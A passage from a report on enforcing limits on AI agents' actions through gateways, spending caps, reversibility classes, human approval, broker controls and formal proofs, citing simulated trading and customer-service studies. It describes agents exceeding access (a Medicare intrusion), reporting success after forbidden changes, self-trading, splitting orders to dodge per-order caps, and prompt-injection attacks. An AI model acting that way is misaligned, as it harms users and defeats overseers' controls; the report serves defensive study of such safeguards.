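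Waiting for someone to notice the breach would not have worked. The SEC's example of a runaway algorithm assumes a delay of two minutes. This breach took place on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, 54 days later, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible government agency on September 10, and the agency's staff found the message the next day in an inbox for public tips.

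### Counting records instead of dollars

A gateway can count an agent's actions even when they have no price. The company might let its agent read 1,000 customer records a day, change 50 and delete none. Ordinary code can enforce these limits, and an attempt to steal the entire customer database would then get only a small part of it.

Counting records works best when the records are similar. One customer's address is about as sensitive as another's, so losing 1,000 addresses is roughly 1,000 times as bad as losing one. A count is much less useful for a folder that contains lunch menus and a master password. In the Medicare case, the agent's access to internal files might have been too small to trigger any practical limit on the number of records.

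The company could give each type of record a weight, for example by counting a password as 10,000 addresses. But it would have to make up these weights, and no market would correct them if they were wrong. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets when losses have no common unit, such as one each for money, lost data, interrupted services and legal exposure. An action would have to fit within every budget. This avoids comparing a lost file with a lost dollar, but someone still has to decide how serious each lost file is.

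The gateway also needs the count before the action happens. A command to delete every record more than a year old doesn't specify how many records that is. The gateway would have to query the database for the number of matching records and let the command run only if that number is within the limit. For disclosures, there may be no useful count, because one sentence in an email can reveal a secret.

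### Can anyone undo it?

Another approach is to judge an action by whether someone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Read a file | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore the original exactly | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
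| R2 | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Book a room with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who can use an account | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | Send confidential data to an outsider | Never act alone |

The spending cap fits R2, where a mistake costs a known amount of money. The higher classes cover many of the actions that a cap cannot measure. Disclosure always belongs in R4, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

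These classes don't require a price, but someone must judge each tool correctly. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with AI assistance, placing 62 percent in R0 and 21 percent in R4. Sufi then reviewed a selection, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were higher. One reviewer with AI help provides weak evidence about which ratings were correct, but the mismatch shows that a tool's class is often open to disagreement.

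The same action can also fall into different classes depending on the circumstances. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. A gateway that receives only a request to close a tab therefore cannot determine whether closing it will destroy unsaved work.

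Undoing an action can itself cause damage. In another experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later change. A more careful method preserved the later change if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line.

*Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the previous state before any destructive action, but acknowledges that this works only inside systems the operator controls. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside those systems. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that developers have to change the tools to make actions easier to undo, because better models and instructions cannot. For example, an email service could hold each of an agent's messages for ten minutes so that someone could cancel it.

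An action's reversibility is a poor guide to whether the agent had permission to take it. Waghmare and Sufi put ordinary requests for web pages in class R0 because they change nothing. If the gateway could not distinguish the Medicare intrusion from an ordinary request, this system might have let the intrusion through automatically. Waghmare and Sufi do not present their classes as a substitute for authorization rules.

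A harmless action can also be dangerous when combined with another. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and sending an email may be routine, but doing both can leak the file. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats outgoing messages as R4 once the agent has read data, unless every recipient is on an approved list.

They tested this on recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their software would have asked for approval before all 29. A simpler rule requiring approval for any action that changed something would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 required treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

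### Holding an action for approval

The suggested policies for R2 to R4 rely heavily on asking a person for approval. Someone who knows the business can recognize that a file is important or that an email is going to the wrong client, which no price or count would show. Approval is also the only one of these substitutes that can use information nobody thought to put into a rule.

The drawback is the number of requests people would have to answer. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, 119, about 15 percent, would have finished without a request.

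Asking less often would miss many attacks. A rule limited to actions that looked especially serious would have produced 1,087 requests in the same harmless runs, but it would have covered only nine of the 29 attack actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene. A single order was enough to overload Citigroup's trader, who dismissed 711 warnings at once.

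The person also needs to understand what the agent is about to do. Most people would approve a request to "retrieve a report from the Medicare statistics portal" because it sounds reasonable. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out how to reverse an action and shows the reviewer those steps before they decide. For a database change, this would help the reviewer see that recovery needs a backup from last week. It would help much less with an action whose description does not reveal what is wrong with it.

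The gateway should reject an action held for approval if nobody answers in time. If silence counted as approval, a runaway agent could get its actions through by sending more requests than people could read. The company could also cap how many requests an agent may have waiting, and stop the agent when it reaches the cap.

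## What do the gateways that agents use today enforce?

Most gateways that agents use today limit which account an agent can use, which tools it can call, or how much money it can spend. Few calculate how much money a particular action could lose. Brokers provide the clearest examples because they publish descriptions of their controls and their customers' agents already trade with real money.

### Robinhood's separate account

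Robinhood, a US broker for individual investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on May 27, 2026. An agent can use only the money that the customer deposits in a separate account. At launch, Robinhood (2026) limited agents to trading shares. Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

Robinhood added options trading over the summer, and Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that crypto followed. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, so customers no longer need to connect one themselves. Finder, a comparison website, wrote in November that agents could buy shares, options and crypto, but could not trade futures or place orders that combine several options.

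By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened these accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, calls these uses transactions, but the tools also look up prices and balances, so the number of trades is probably far lower. Finder gives later figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading, or roughly $8,000 per customer.

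According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can read the positions, balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Restricting the agent's trades to a separate account therefore protects the money in the customer's other accounts, but not the information about it.

### What the deposit limits

If a customer deposits $1,000 and the agent only buys shares outright, the customer cannot lose more than $1,000, because a share's price cannot fall below zero. Like the total threshold in the market access rule, the deposit caps the loss no matter how fast the agent trades or how long the customer takes to notice.

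It does not cap the number of orders, so an agent could buy and sell the same $1,000 of shares all day, losing a little each time to the gap between the buying and selling prices. If each round trip cost 0.1 percent, 100 of them would cost about $95.

For some other kinds of trade, the loss can exceed the deposit. The table shows what could happen to an account with $1,000 in it if the broker allowed each trade.

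| What the agent does | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Buys $1,000 of shares | $1,000 |
| Buys $1,000 of options | $1,000 |
| Borrows $1,000 and buys $2,000 of shares | $2,000, plus interest |
| Borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less | No limit |
| Sells the right to buy shares that the customer does not own | No limit |

A broker will normally demand more money or close the position before losses get very large, but prices can move too fast for that. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* describes a fund, run by people, that sold uncovered options on natural gas. In 2018, after the gas price jumped 18 percent, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and they might owe more.

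Robinhood keeps the most dangerous trades out of agents' accounts. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* found that Robinhood offered agents neither uncovered options nor borrowing. Robinhood's official pages were inconsistent about which other options trades agents could make. A support article described agents as buying options, while the order tool's description also allowed them to sell options backed by shares or cash and to combine several options in one order. Finder's account is closer to the support article.

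Despite these restrictions, Robinhood warns on its product page that some complex options strategies can lose more than the customer invested. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, gives a similar warning about accounts that can borrow. The deposit appears to cap what a customer's agent can lose today, but only while Robinhood bars these accounts from borrowing and from trading uncovered options.

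### Previews and approvals

Robinhood gives outside agents one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists them separately, and *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* found that the agent or the customer can skip the simulation. The simulation is weaker than an ordinary soft alert because it is optional and its warnings go first to the agent trying to place the order.

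Approval by the customer is a stronger check. Agents in Robinhood's own app need approval for every trade by default, although the customer can turn this setting off at any time. Finder reports that Robinhood was still introducing the setting for outside agents in November and that some customers did not have it. Without it, a customer can tell the agent to ask for approval, but the check then depends on the agent following that instruction.

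Roberts also reports that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time. This limit would be useful alongside the deposit if Robinhood's systems enforce it. Robinhood's announcement mentions only "limits you set" and does not explain whether the platform blocks larger orders or the model is just told not to place them. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* gives Robinhood partial credit for its pre-trade limits, a grade that covers controls that are optional or that an agent can clear.

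Approvals will matter more when Robinhood introduces Loops, which are instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, even overnight. The employee agreement describes similar scheduled tasks that can run as often as once a minute. With approvals off, such a task can keep placing trades until someone pauses or deletes it.

Under the same agreement, disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. European trading firms must have a kill switch that can cancel open orders. If Robinhood's customer terms match the agreement on this point, a customer who disconnects a malfunctioning agent still has to find and cancel its open orders.

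### Where the market access rule applies

An agent's order for shares or options must pass the market access rule's checks if a broker sends it to an exchange, but those checks may do little to protect the agent's owner. Market makers pay Robinhood to send them its customers' orders. If a market maker sends such an order on to an exchange, the market maker must run the checks, and its credit threshold would then apply to Robinhood as a whole, not to one customer with $1,000. If the market maker fills the order itself, the order may never reach a venue that the rule covers.

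A large enough order would still fail a size or price check. But a faulty agent could empty a small account without coming near any limit designed for a broker. The deposit protects the customer in that case, but the market access rule doesn't require it.

Robinhood applies a price check to crypto market orders by converting them into limit orders, according to its page *Buying and selling crypto*. The limit is up to 1 percent above the current price for purchases and 5 percent below it for sales. If a coin costs $100, a purchase cannot go through above $101, and a sale cannot go through below $95. The page describes this check as applying to crypto market orders in general, so it presumably covers agents' orders too.

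### A survey of options agents

Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena's *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (October 2026) is the broadest comparison of brokers' controls on agents, though it covers only options trading. Wang and Saxena started with 765 GitHub projects and used a keyword filter to narrow them to 468. They read those and kept the 215 in which a language model helps make options decisions or can place options orders.

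Wang and Saxena then scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. The systems were eight broker interfaces for agents, 16 open-source projects and two academic systems. A safeguard got full credit only if code, settings or the platform's policy enforced it outside the language model. It got partial credit if it was optional, if it relied on the model to follow an instruction, or if the agent could clear it.

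| Finding | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 of those 22 |
| Calculate and limit the maximum loss before a trade | 4 of those 22 |
| Can act with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Broker interfaces that can reach unbounded loss | 6 of 8 |

The figure of ten systems with a pre-trade limit is generous because Wang and Saxena count mandatory human approval as such a limit. Two of the three broker interfaces with full credit, those of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, require the customer to approve every order, but their documented controls include no automatic cap on an order's size or loss.

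Six of the ten also come from a group of little-used projects the researchers chose for their varied designs. Among the other 15 systems that can place orders, only four have a pre-trade limit. The two projects with the most safeguards each enforce eight outside the model, but they have zero and three stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. No broker interface enforces more than three safeguards.

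Other choices may make the systems look worse than they are in practice. The scores come from public documents and code, so a safeguard that a broker does not disclose counts as absent. They also assume the most permissive settings and the highest level of options trading that the broker allows. Many customers do not have permission to sell uncovered options, so their agents cannot either. One person scored the first systems and language models helped score the rest. The study does not report testing whether a second person would give the same scores.

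Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money, so their study measures what the systems would let agents do, not how often agents do it. Still, most of the broker interfaces would let an agent make a trade with unlimited potential loss, which is a serious weakness.

### Why a size limit need not limit the loss

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose an agent sells a put with a strike price of $100 and buys another with a strike price of $95. Each covers 100 shares, and the agent receives $1 a share overall. The second put protects it if the price collapses, because the agent can sell at $95 the shares it has to buy at $100. The most it can lose is

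($100 − $95 − $1) × 100 = $400

Now suppose the agent leaves out the second put. If the shares become worthless, it still has to pay $100 for each of them, and Wang and Saxena calculate the maximum loss as

($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900

This is almost 25 times as much. (The true figure would be slightly lower, because the agent would also save the cost of the second put.)

A limit of ten contracts per order would allow both trades, though at that size the first could lose $4,000 and the second $99,000. The riskier order contains half as many options, so it looks smaller. A limit on the total strike price would cap the loss on the uncovered put, but it would restrict the protected trade just as much. It could not cap the loss on an uncovered call, because the seller must supply shares at a fixed price and there is no ceiling on what those shares could cost to buy.

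The earlier sections treated *v*, the value of an action, as the amount at risk. The price of the order is a good measure of that amount for shares bought outright, but the gateway has to calculate the possible loss separately for options.

The maximum loss is simple to calculate when all the options expire on the same day. Software can work out the profit or loss at a share price of zero and at each strike price, then check whether the loss keeps growing above the highest strike. If it does, the loss is unbounded and the broker should reject the order. Otherwise, the largest of these losses is the most the agent can lose if it holds the options until they expire.

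The protection can still disappear later if only one of the two options trades, or if the agent sells the protective one first. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the maximum loss for each part of an order as well as for the whole. Taken literally, this would reject many safe trades, because one part can be dangerous on its own, as the first put in the example is. It seems better to require both parts to trade together or not at all, and to check again before the agent closes either one. One of the open-source projects already sends each combination as a single order.

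### Limits that do not apply to the order

Some systems contain a suitable check but don't use it where it is needed. Webull's agent interface includes code to control the value and quantity of orders, but Wang and Saxena found that the code that checks options orders never calls it. Similarly, Knight's 33 Account had a $2 million limit that could not block an order.

At the broker tastytrade, an agent must test an order before submitting it. The test produces a code, and the agent has 60 seconds to use it. The check can catch an order that has changed since the test, but a bad order will pass if the agent submits it unchanged, because the same agent requests the code and uses it. Under the market access rule, a broker could not let a customer approve its own orders like this.

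Interactive Brokers and TradeStation instead have the customer approve the agent's orders. This prevents the agent from acting alone but doesn't limit the loss. A customer may approve an order to sell an uncovered option because it looks routine and brings in money immediately. Approval would be more useful if the broker also showed its own calculation of the maximum loss through a channel the agent does not control, as Wang and Saxena suggest.

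One open-source project, which trades with simulated money, reverses the usual order by having ordinary code first choose which trades are acceptable and letting the language model only decline them. The model can turn down good trades, but it cannot create a dangerous one. This is much safer than asking a model to follow a written limit, although it leaves the model with less to do.

Brokers could remove the largest risk without changing any agent. In the United States, a broker must assess a customer's experience and finances before approving them for particular kinds of options trading. Most of the broker interfaces let the agent use whatever permissions the customer has, even though an experienced customer may connect a badly written agent. Wang and Saxena recommend giving the agent its own permission level, which would exclude uncovered options unless the broker separately approves them.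 Customers can already do something similar by connecting the agent to an account without permission to trade uncovered options.

### Spending limits on payment cards

Robinhood launched a payment card for agents on the same day as its agent trading accounts. The customer connects the agent to a virtual card with its own number and sets a spending limit that the agent cannot change. By default, the agent cannot see the customer's main card number or other Robinhood account information. The customer can require approval for each purchase, set monthly limits, and delete the card at any time.

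The card's limit is attached to the card, unlike a gateway that the agent's own software has to call. It should apply at any shop that accepts the number, whether the purchase comes from the agent, a faulty copy of it or a thief. The shop does not need to know that the buyer is an AI agent. The limit is therefore hard to bypass by accident, at least as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

Robinhood suggests asking the agent to buy ingredients for a cake without spending more than $50. The $50 is an instruction to the agent, whereas the card limit is a hard block. If the card has a monthly limit of $500, an agent that ignores or misunderstands the instruction could spend ten times what the customer intended. A customer who wants a firm limit of $50 would have to set it on the card or approve the purchase.

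A card limit also counts only charges made to the card. It may miss a booking that the hotel will charge for next month, or the later renewals of a subscription, unlike a gateway that adds up open commitments. Deleting the card would stop further charges to it, but the customer might still owe the money.

The limit does not check whether the purchase was sensible. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, and help resolve a dispute. This happens after the agent has spent the money, though it may recover some of it.

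### General-purpose gateways

The large cloud providers sell gateways for agents that do all kinds of work. Amazon's and Google's both use hard blocks. Amazon's enforces rules that the company using it writes, such as a $500 limit on refunds. Google's starts by blocking every tool that an administrator has not authorized.

Google's default is equivalent to a broker's list of permitted customers and securities, and it prevents a forgotten setting from giving an agent access to everything. It does not limit how often the agent uses an authorized tool or how much it spends through that tool.

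Amazon's sample rule does not limit the total either, because it applies to each refund separately. To cap refunds at $5,000 a day, for example, the gateway would also need to keep a running total.

A broker knows what an order is and can look up a current price. A general-purpose gateway receives a tool's name and some details, and the company has to decide which details matter. A limit on the "amount" field can stop a refund that is too large, but not one sent to the wrong customer. The protection therefore depends mostly on how good the company's rules are.

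In trading terms, the cloud provider resembles an independent supplier of risk-checking software, while the company is both broker and customer and chooses the limits for its own agent. This is less worrying than a trading firm choosing its own limits at a broker's risk, because the company bears the losses from many of its agent's mistakes. But the company has less reason to be careful about harm to other people, which matters for the later question of whether gateways should be compulsory.

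### How they compare with the rule's checks

The table covers the controls the companies describe for agents, plus Robinhood's crypto price check. It leaves out the market access checks that a broker must run on orders sent to an exchange, because those apply whether or not an agent placed the order.

| | Market access rule | Robinhood's trading account | Robinhood's agent card | Amazon's and Google's gateways |
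|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | At the broker, before the exchange | At the broker | On the card | Between the agent and its tools |
| Permitted actions | Hard block on unapproved traders and restricted securities | Trades only in the separate account; no uncovered options | Only the virtual card | Google blocks unauthorized tools by default |
| Size of one action | Hard block | Customer can set a limit; how it works is unclear | Optional approval of each purchase | Hard block if the company writes a rule, as in Amazon's refund example |
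| Price | Hard block | Hard block on crypto market orders | None described | Depends on the company's rules |
| Repeated actions | Hard block on apparent duplicates | None described | None described | None in the examples |
| Total | Hard block at a credit or capital threshold | The deposit, if the agent cannot borrow or sell uncovered options | Hard block at the spending limit | Needs a running total |
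| Who sets the limits | The broker | Robinhood chooses the permitted trades; the customer chooses the deposit | The customer | The company using the gateway |
| Human approval | Not required | On by default in the app; not yet available to all customers with outside agents | Optional | Depends on the company's rules |

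## How do checks change what agents do, and at what cost?

Checks written in ordinary code reliably stop the actions their rules describe, at least in simulations. They can prevent agents from completing anywhere from none to most of their work, depending on how tight and how well written the limits are. Some checks help agents finish more tasks. But blocking an agent's mistakes does not necessarily make it better at avoiding them, and we may learn nothing about an agent from a clean record under a strict gate.

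### An agent that traded with itself

The most detailed test uses *TradeGauntlet*, a simulated stock market that Sandip Nandi and three colleagues built to measure both what controls prevent and what downsides they have. In November 2026 they reported 1,680 sessions in which either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded for 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the market's open orders, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, then submitted new orders.

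Each session gave the model one of two legitimate tasks. It either had to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) at low cost, or act as a market maker without building up a position of more than 30 lots. The sessions also had different gates:

- With no gate, the only restriction was a limit on the account's largest possible position.
- The per-order gate also rejected any order that was too large, that would trade with one of the agent's own orders, or that would spread its orders over a third price on the same side.
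- The aggregate gate added a cap on the total size of the agent's open orders on each side.

On the buying task, neither model set off an alarm for improper trading. Sonnet bought nearly all of its 40 lots, and Haiku bought about 60 percent. The aggregate cap lowered Haiku's figure by about 5 percentage points.

In market making, every alarm was for a self-trade, in which the agent was both buyer and seller. For example, an agent might offer to sell at $20.02 and, when the price rises, bid $20.03 without canceling the old offer. The exchange then matches the two orders. Self-trades can make a market look busier than it is, and deliberate ones can be illegal. The simulator's alarms don't distinguish deliberate self-trades from accidental ones.

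The table shows the market-making results without a gate and with the aggregate gate. The last column gives the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, since a market maker is supposed to do both.

| Model | Conduct reminder | Gate | Sessions with a self-trade | Average lots traded on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
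| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15 percent, averaged over sessions with and without the reminder. Most of that reduction had little to do with self-trades or the cap. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule against using a third price, 16 would have been self-trades, and only nine exceeded the aggregate cap. A gate that blocked only self-trades would probably have prevented every alarm in the study while reducing trading much less. The third-price rule is meant to stop a different kind of misconduct, which neither model committed.

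The 15 percent figure comes from a very simple market with one security, one account under test, no delays and no rival traders adapting to the agent. The study also covers only two models from one company. The cost could easily be higher or lower in a real market.

### Does reminding the agent help?

In half the sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Without a gate, the reminder cut the number of sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from ten to two, with no clear loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its two-sided trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit. Haiku also gave at least one unreadable reply in 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with four of 360 without it. The comparisons exclude these sessions, which could have biased the results.

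A reminder's effect is hard to interpret without knowing what adding a different sentence would have done. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using agents that repair faulty programs. They capped an agent's tokens at roughly enough for two attempts and ran 136 tasks four times under each condition.

| Condition | Runs that solved the task |
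|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% |
| Cap, with nothing said about it | 53.5% |
| Cap, with a sentence stating the budget | 57.9% |
| Cap, with an unrelated sentence of similar length | 60.7% |

An unrelated sentence improved results at least as much as stating the budget did. *TradeGauntlet* did not test its reminder against such a control, so some of the reminder's effect on Sonnet may have come from adding any sentence at all.

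The cap itself cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the agents solved 20 percentage points fewer tasks. A quarter of the "uncapped" runs continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, so much of the saving probably came from stopping runs that were making no progress. On a smaller set of tasks, agents solved 63 percent with enough tokens for one attempt and 82 percent with enough for four. These were short repairs by an open model, and a cap might affect a stronger agent on a large project quite differently.

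### Six orders of ten

The per-order gate accepts orders of up to 20 lots, twice the 10 lots normally available at the best price on each side in the simulator. It rejects an order for 60 lots but accepts six 10-lot orders at the same price, because it checks each order separately and never adds them up.

The aggregate gate compares the same 20-lot limit with all the agent's open orders on that side, including the new one:

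- First order: 0 + 10 = 10, accepted
- Second order: 10 + 10 = 20, accepted
- Third order: 20 + 10 = 30, rejected

The researchers tried a script that splits 60 lots this way on 40 simulated price paths. Enough orders got through to set off an alarm for total size on all 40 paths under the per-order gate, and on none under the aggregate gate. But the aggregate gate checks only when a new order arrives, so if other traders withdraw, the agent's existing orders can become too large for the market without triggering a check.

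Limits on single refunds or purchases have the same gap. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies and exceeds a daily spending limit through purchases that are each allowed.

A running total would catch this, but it does not ensure that the agent spends sensibly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models that had fixed budgets to buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent already had, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine demands it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Chen and colleagues, who work for a company that runs a gateway to AI models, recommend checking receipts before each payment. They did not test this check, which would be equivalent to a broker's duplicate test.

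### Why zero alarms may mean nothing

With the gate in place, Sonnet still tried to place 16 orders that would have traded against its own. The gate rejects any such order, so the self-trade alarm has nothing to detect, and the zeros in the first table are not evidence that Sonnet behaved better.

The aggregate cap has a similar effect on the alarm for total size, and *TradeGauntlet* includes a short proof. Market depth is the quantity that other traders are offering at the best prices. When each order arrives, the gate keeps the agent's open orders on one side to at most *m* times the depth at that moment. The alarm sounds if the remaining total of a group of those orders reaches *k* times *D*, where *D* is the greatest depth at the time any order in the group arrived. The proof assumes that *m* is less than *k* and that every order in the group passed the gate.

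1. Consider the moment when the gate accepted the last order in the group. The agent's open orders, including that one, came to at most *m* times the depth at that moment.
2. That depth was no greater than *D*, so the total was at most *m* × *D*.
3. After that, the group's total can only shrink, as orders trade or the agent cancels them.
4. When the alarm checks the group, the total is therefore still at most *m* × *D*, which is less than *k* × *D*. The alarm cannot sound.

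In the simulator, *m* is 2 and *k* is 3. With a steady depth of 10 lots, the gate stops the agent at 20 lots, but the alarm would go off only at 30. As long as depth stays steady, the alarm therefore never goes off, however recklessly the agent trades.

The gate does what it should, and the proof does not count against it. But a company that counts only alarms cannot tell whether its agent has improved or the gate is just blocking its bad orders. To find out, it would also have to record rejected orders and preferably test the agent in a simulator with the gate switched off.

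### How much harm gets past a cap

Automated searches found order patterns that none of the simulator's alarm rules caught. The researchers then measured how much these patterns gained from the way prices react to visible orders, and how much of that gain a cap removed.

The default cap of twice the market's depth reduced the best gains found by roughly 37 to 44 percent, and a stricter cap equal to the depth reduced them by 59 to 67 percent. These are rough comparisons between the best results of different searches, some tested on different price paths. They also depend on an assumption about which orders move prices. When only orders close to the best price counted, the default cap reduced the gains by 0 to 24 percent, and the stricter cap by about half.

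Tightening the cap hindered honest traders. In tests of several simple scripted traders with legitimate goals, the default cap barely affected most of them. Under the stricter cap, one script completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and two large market makers were almost entirely shut out.

Another rule blocked new orders from traders who had recently canceled more than 90 percent of their orders. Under the default gate, a large market maker lost 9 percent of its volume in 12-minute sessions, mostly because of this rule. In hour-long sessions, the rule repeatedly locked the market maker out, and it lost 75 percent. Defenders of naked access had worried about filters that penalize this style of trading, and the worry seems justified here.

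Better detection might help where caps fall short. A statistical detector flagged all 2,400 test sessions that used the patterns from the main search, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker. The detector was trained on similar patterns, so it would probably do worse against unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also asked Sonnet to look for patterns that would evade the rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. This is mildly encouraging about Sonnet but offers a broker little protection, because an ordinary search program found such patterns without a language model.

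### Proving that an action obeys a limit

Somebody has to turn written limits into code before a gateway can enforce them, and the code may contain mistakes. Rashie and Rashi propose reducing this risk with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their system would work as follows:

1. A compliance officer writes a limit in ordinary English.
2. Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, translates it into Lean.
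3. Lean checks the translation for logical errors, and Aristotle revises it until it passes.
4. When an agent proposes a trade, the gateway treats "this trade obeys the limits" as a statement to prove. It lets the trade through only if Lean accepts the proof.

The paper describes how this could enforce the market access rule, but it reports no experiment of its own. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a different language for access rules. The paper leaves measuring how often Aristotle mistranslates a policy to a future trial, in which the system would check trades without blocking them.

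The main objection is that a language model translates the rules, which brings back the unpredictability that the proofs are supposed to remove. For a firm with $10 million, the paper's example rule, "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital," could mean that no single trade may exceed $1 million, or that the day's trades together may not. An agent that made ten trades of $900,000 would obey the first version and break the second by $8 million. Lean would accept either version, because both are logically sound. Rashie and Rashi acknowledge that translation is the system's main weakness, and that an attacker might exploit it to get a forbidden action approved.

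The objection is serious but does not rule out the idea. The translation happens once, in advance, so people can read it and test it on sample trades before anyone relies on it. After that, the same trade in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, whereas a language model that judged each trade as it came in could make a new mistake each time.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built and tested a system like this for customer service agents. For one set of tests, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, which produced 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. The researchers proved that their program allows an action exactly when the Lean rules do. The proof cannot show that the rules match the company's policy, or that the program has the right facts. In the tests, a separate model stood in for the screen where customers confirm a change,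 and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

### Limits on customer service agents

Sankar and colleagues tried five open models on τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent helps simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. They also used a test in which attackers give the agent malicious instructions, either directly or hidden in material it reads. In this second test, they let agents look up information but not change anything.

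| Test | Harm without the guard | Harm with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | At least 33 forbidden changes | None | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct attacks, all seven areas | 57.9% succeed | 5.9% succeed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct attacks, phone company only | 55.1% succeed | 2.4% succeed | 75% | 75% |

In the customer service test, the guard stopped every forbidden change, and the small drop in completed tasks could easily be due to chance. When agents were under attack, forbidding all changes prevented most of the harm but also most of the useful work, except at the phone company, where ordinary tasks rarely required a change. Reporting only the fall in successful attacks would make forbidding all changes look far better than it is.

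The number of blocked actions can also overstate how much harm the checks prevented. The guard blocked 1,702 requests over two versions of the customer service test, far more than the 33 forbidden changes agents are known to have made without it. Many blocked requests would probably have failed anyway, such as attempts to use tools that only the customer had, and others were repeats. Citigroup's blocked orders similarly overstated the losses its controls prevented.

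Telling the agent why the guard had blocked a request made it less likely to keep trying. Blocked requests fell from 983 with a bare refusal to 719 with an explanation. Task completion was 70.9 percent with an explanation and 68.9 percent without one, a difference that may be due to chance.

The guard checks only actions, so it could not stop an agent from giving harmful advice. In customer service and travel, attacks that worked through the agent's written reply succeeded 41 percent of the time without the guard and 30 percent with it.

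Checks can also increase the number of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline part of τ²-bench. The booking system there carries out any properly formatted request, even one that the airline's policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a nonrefundable ticket, see no error and report success. In 78 percent of one model's failures, the final records were wrong although no tool had returned an error.

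Four added checks examined the booking before allowing a change. With them, GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, completed 42.0 percent of tasks instead of 29.6 percent, and a repeat with new random settings produced almost the same gain. The more capable GPT-5.2 went from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but nobody has repeated that test. The improvement makes sense because a forbidden change spoils the task, while a rejection lets the agent try again. Extra checks did not help in the retail part, where the shop's own tools already enforced many of the rules.

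Some checks were much more accurate than others. The check on cancellations blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while the check on baggage blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. Reddy and colleagues judged each rejection by comparing it with the correct way to complete the task. A company whose agents handle real customers wouldn't have the correct answers in advance, so it would need people to review a sample of the rejections.

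## Can limits on each agent prevent a cascade among many?

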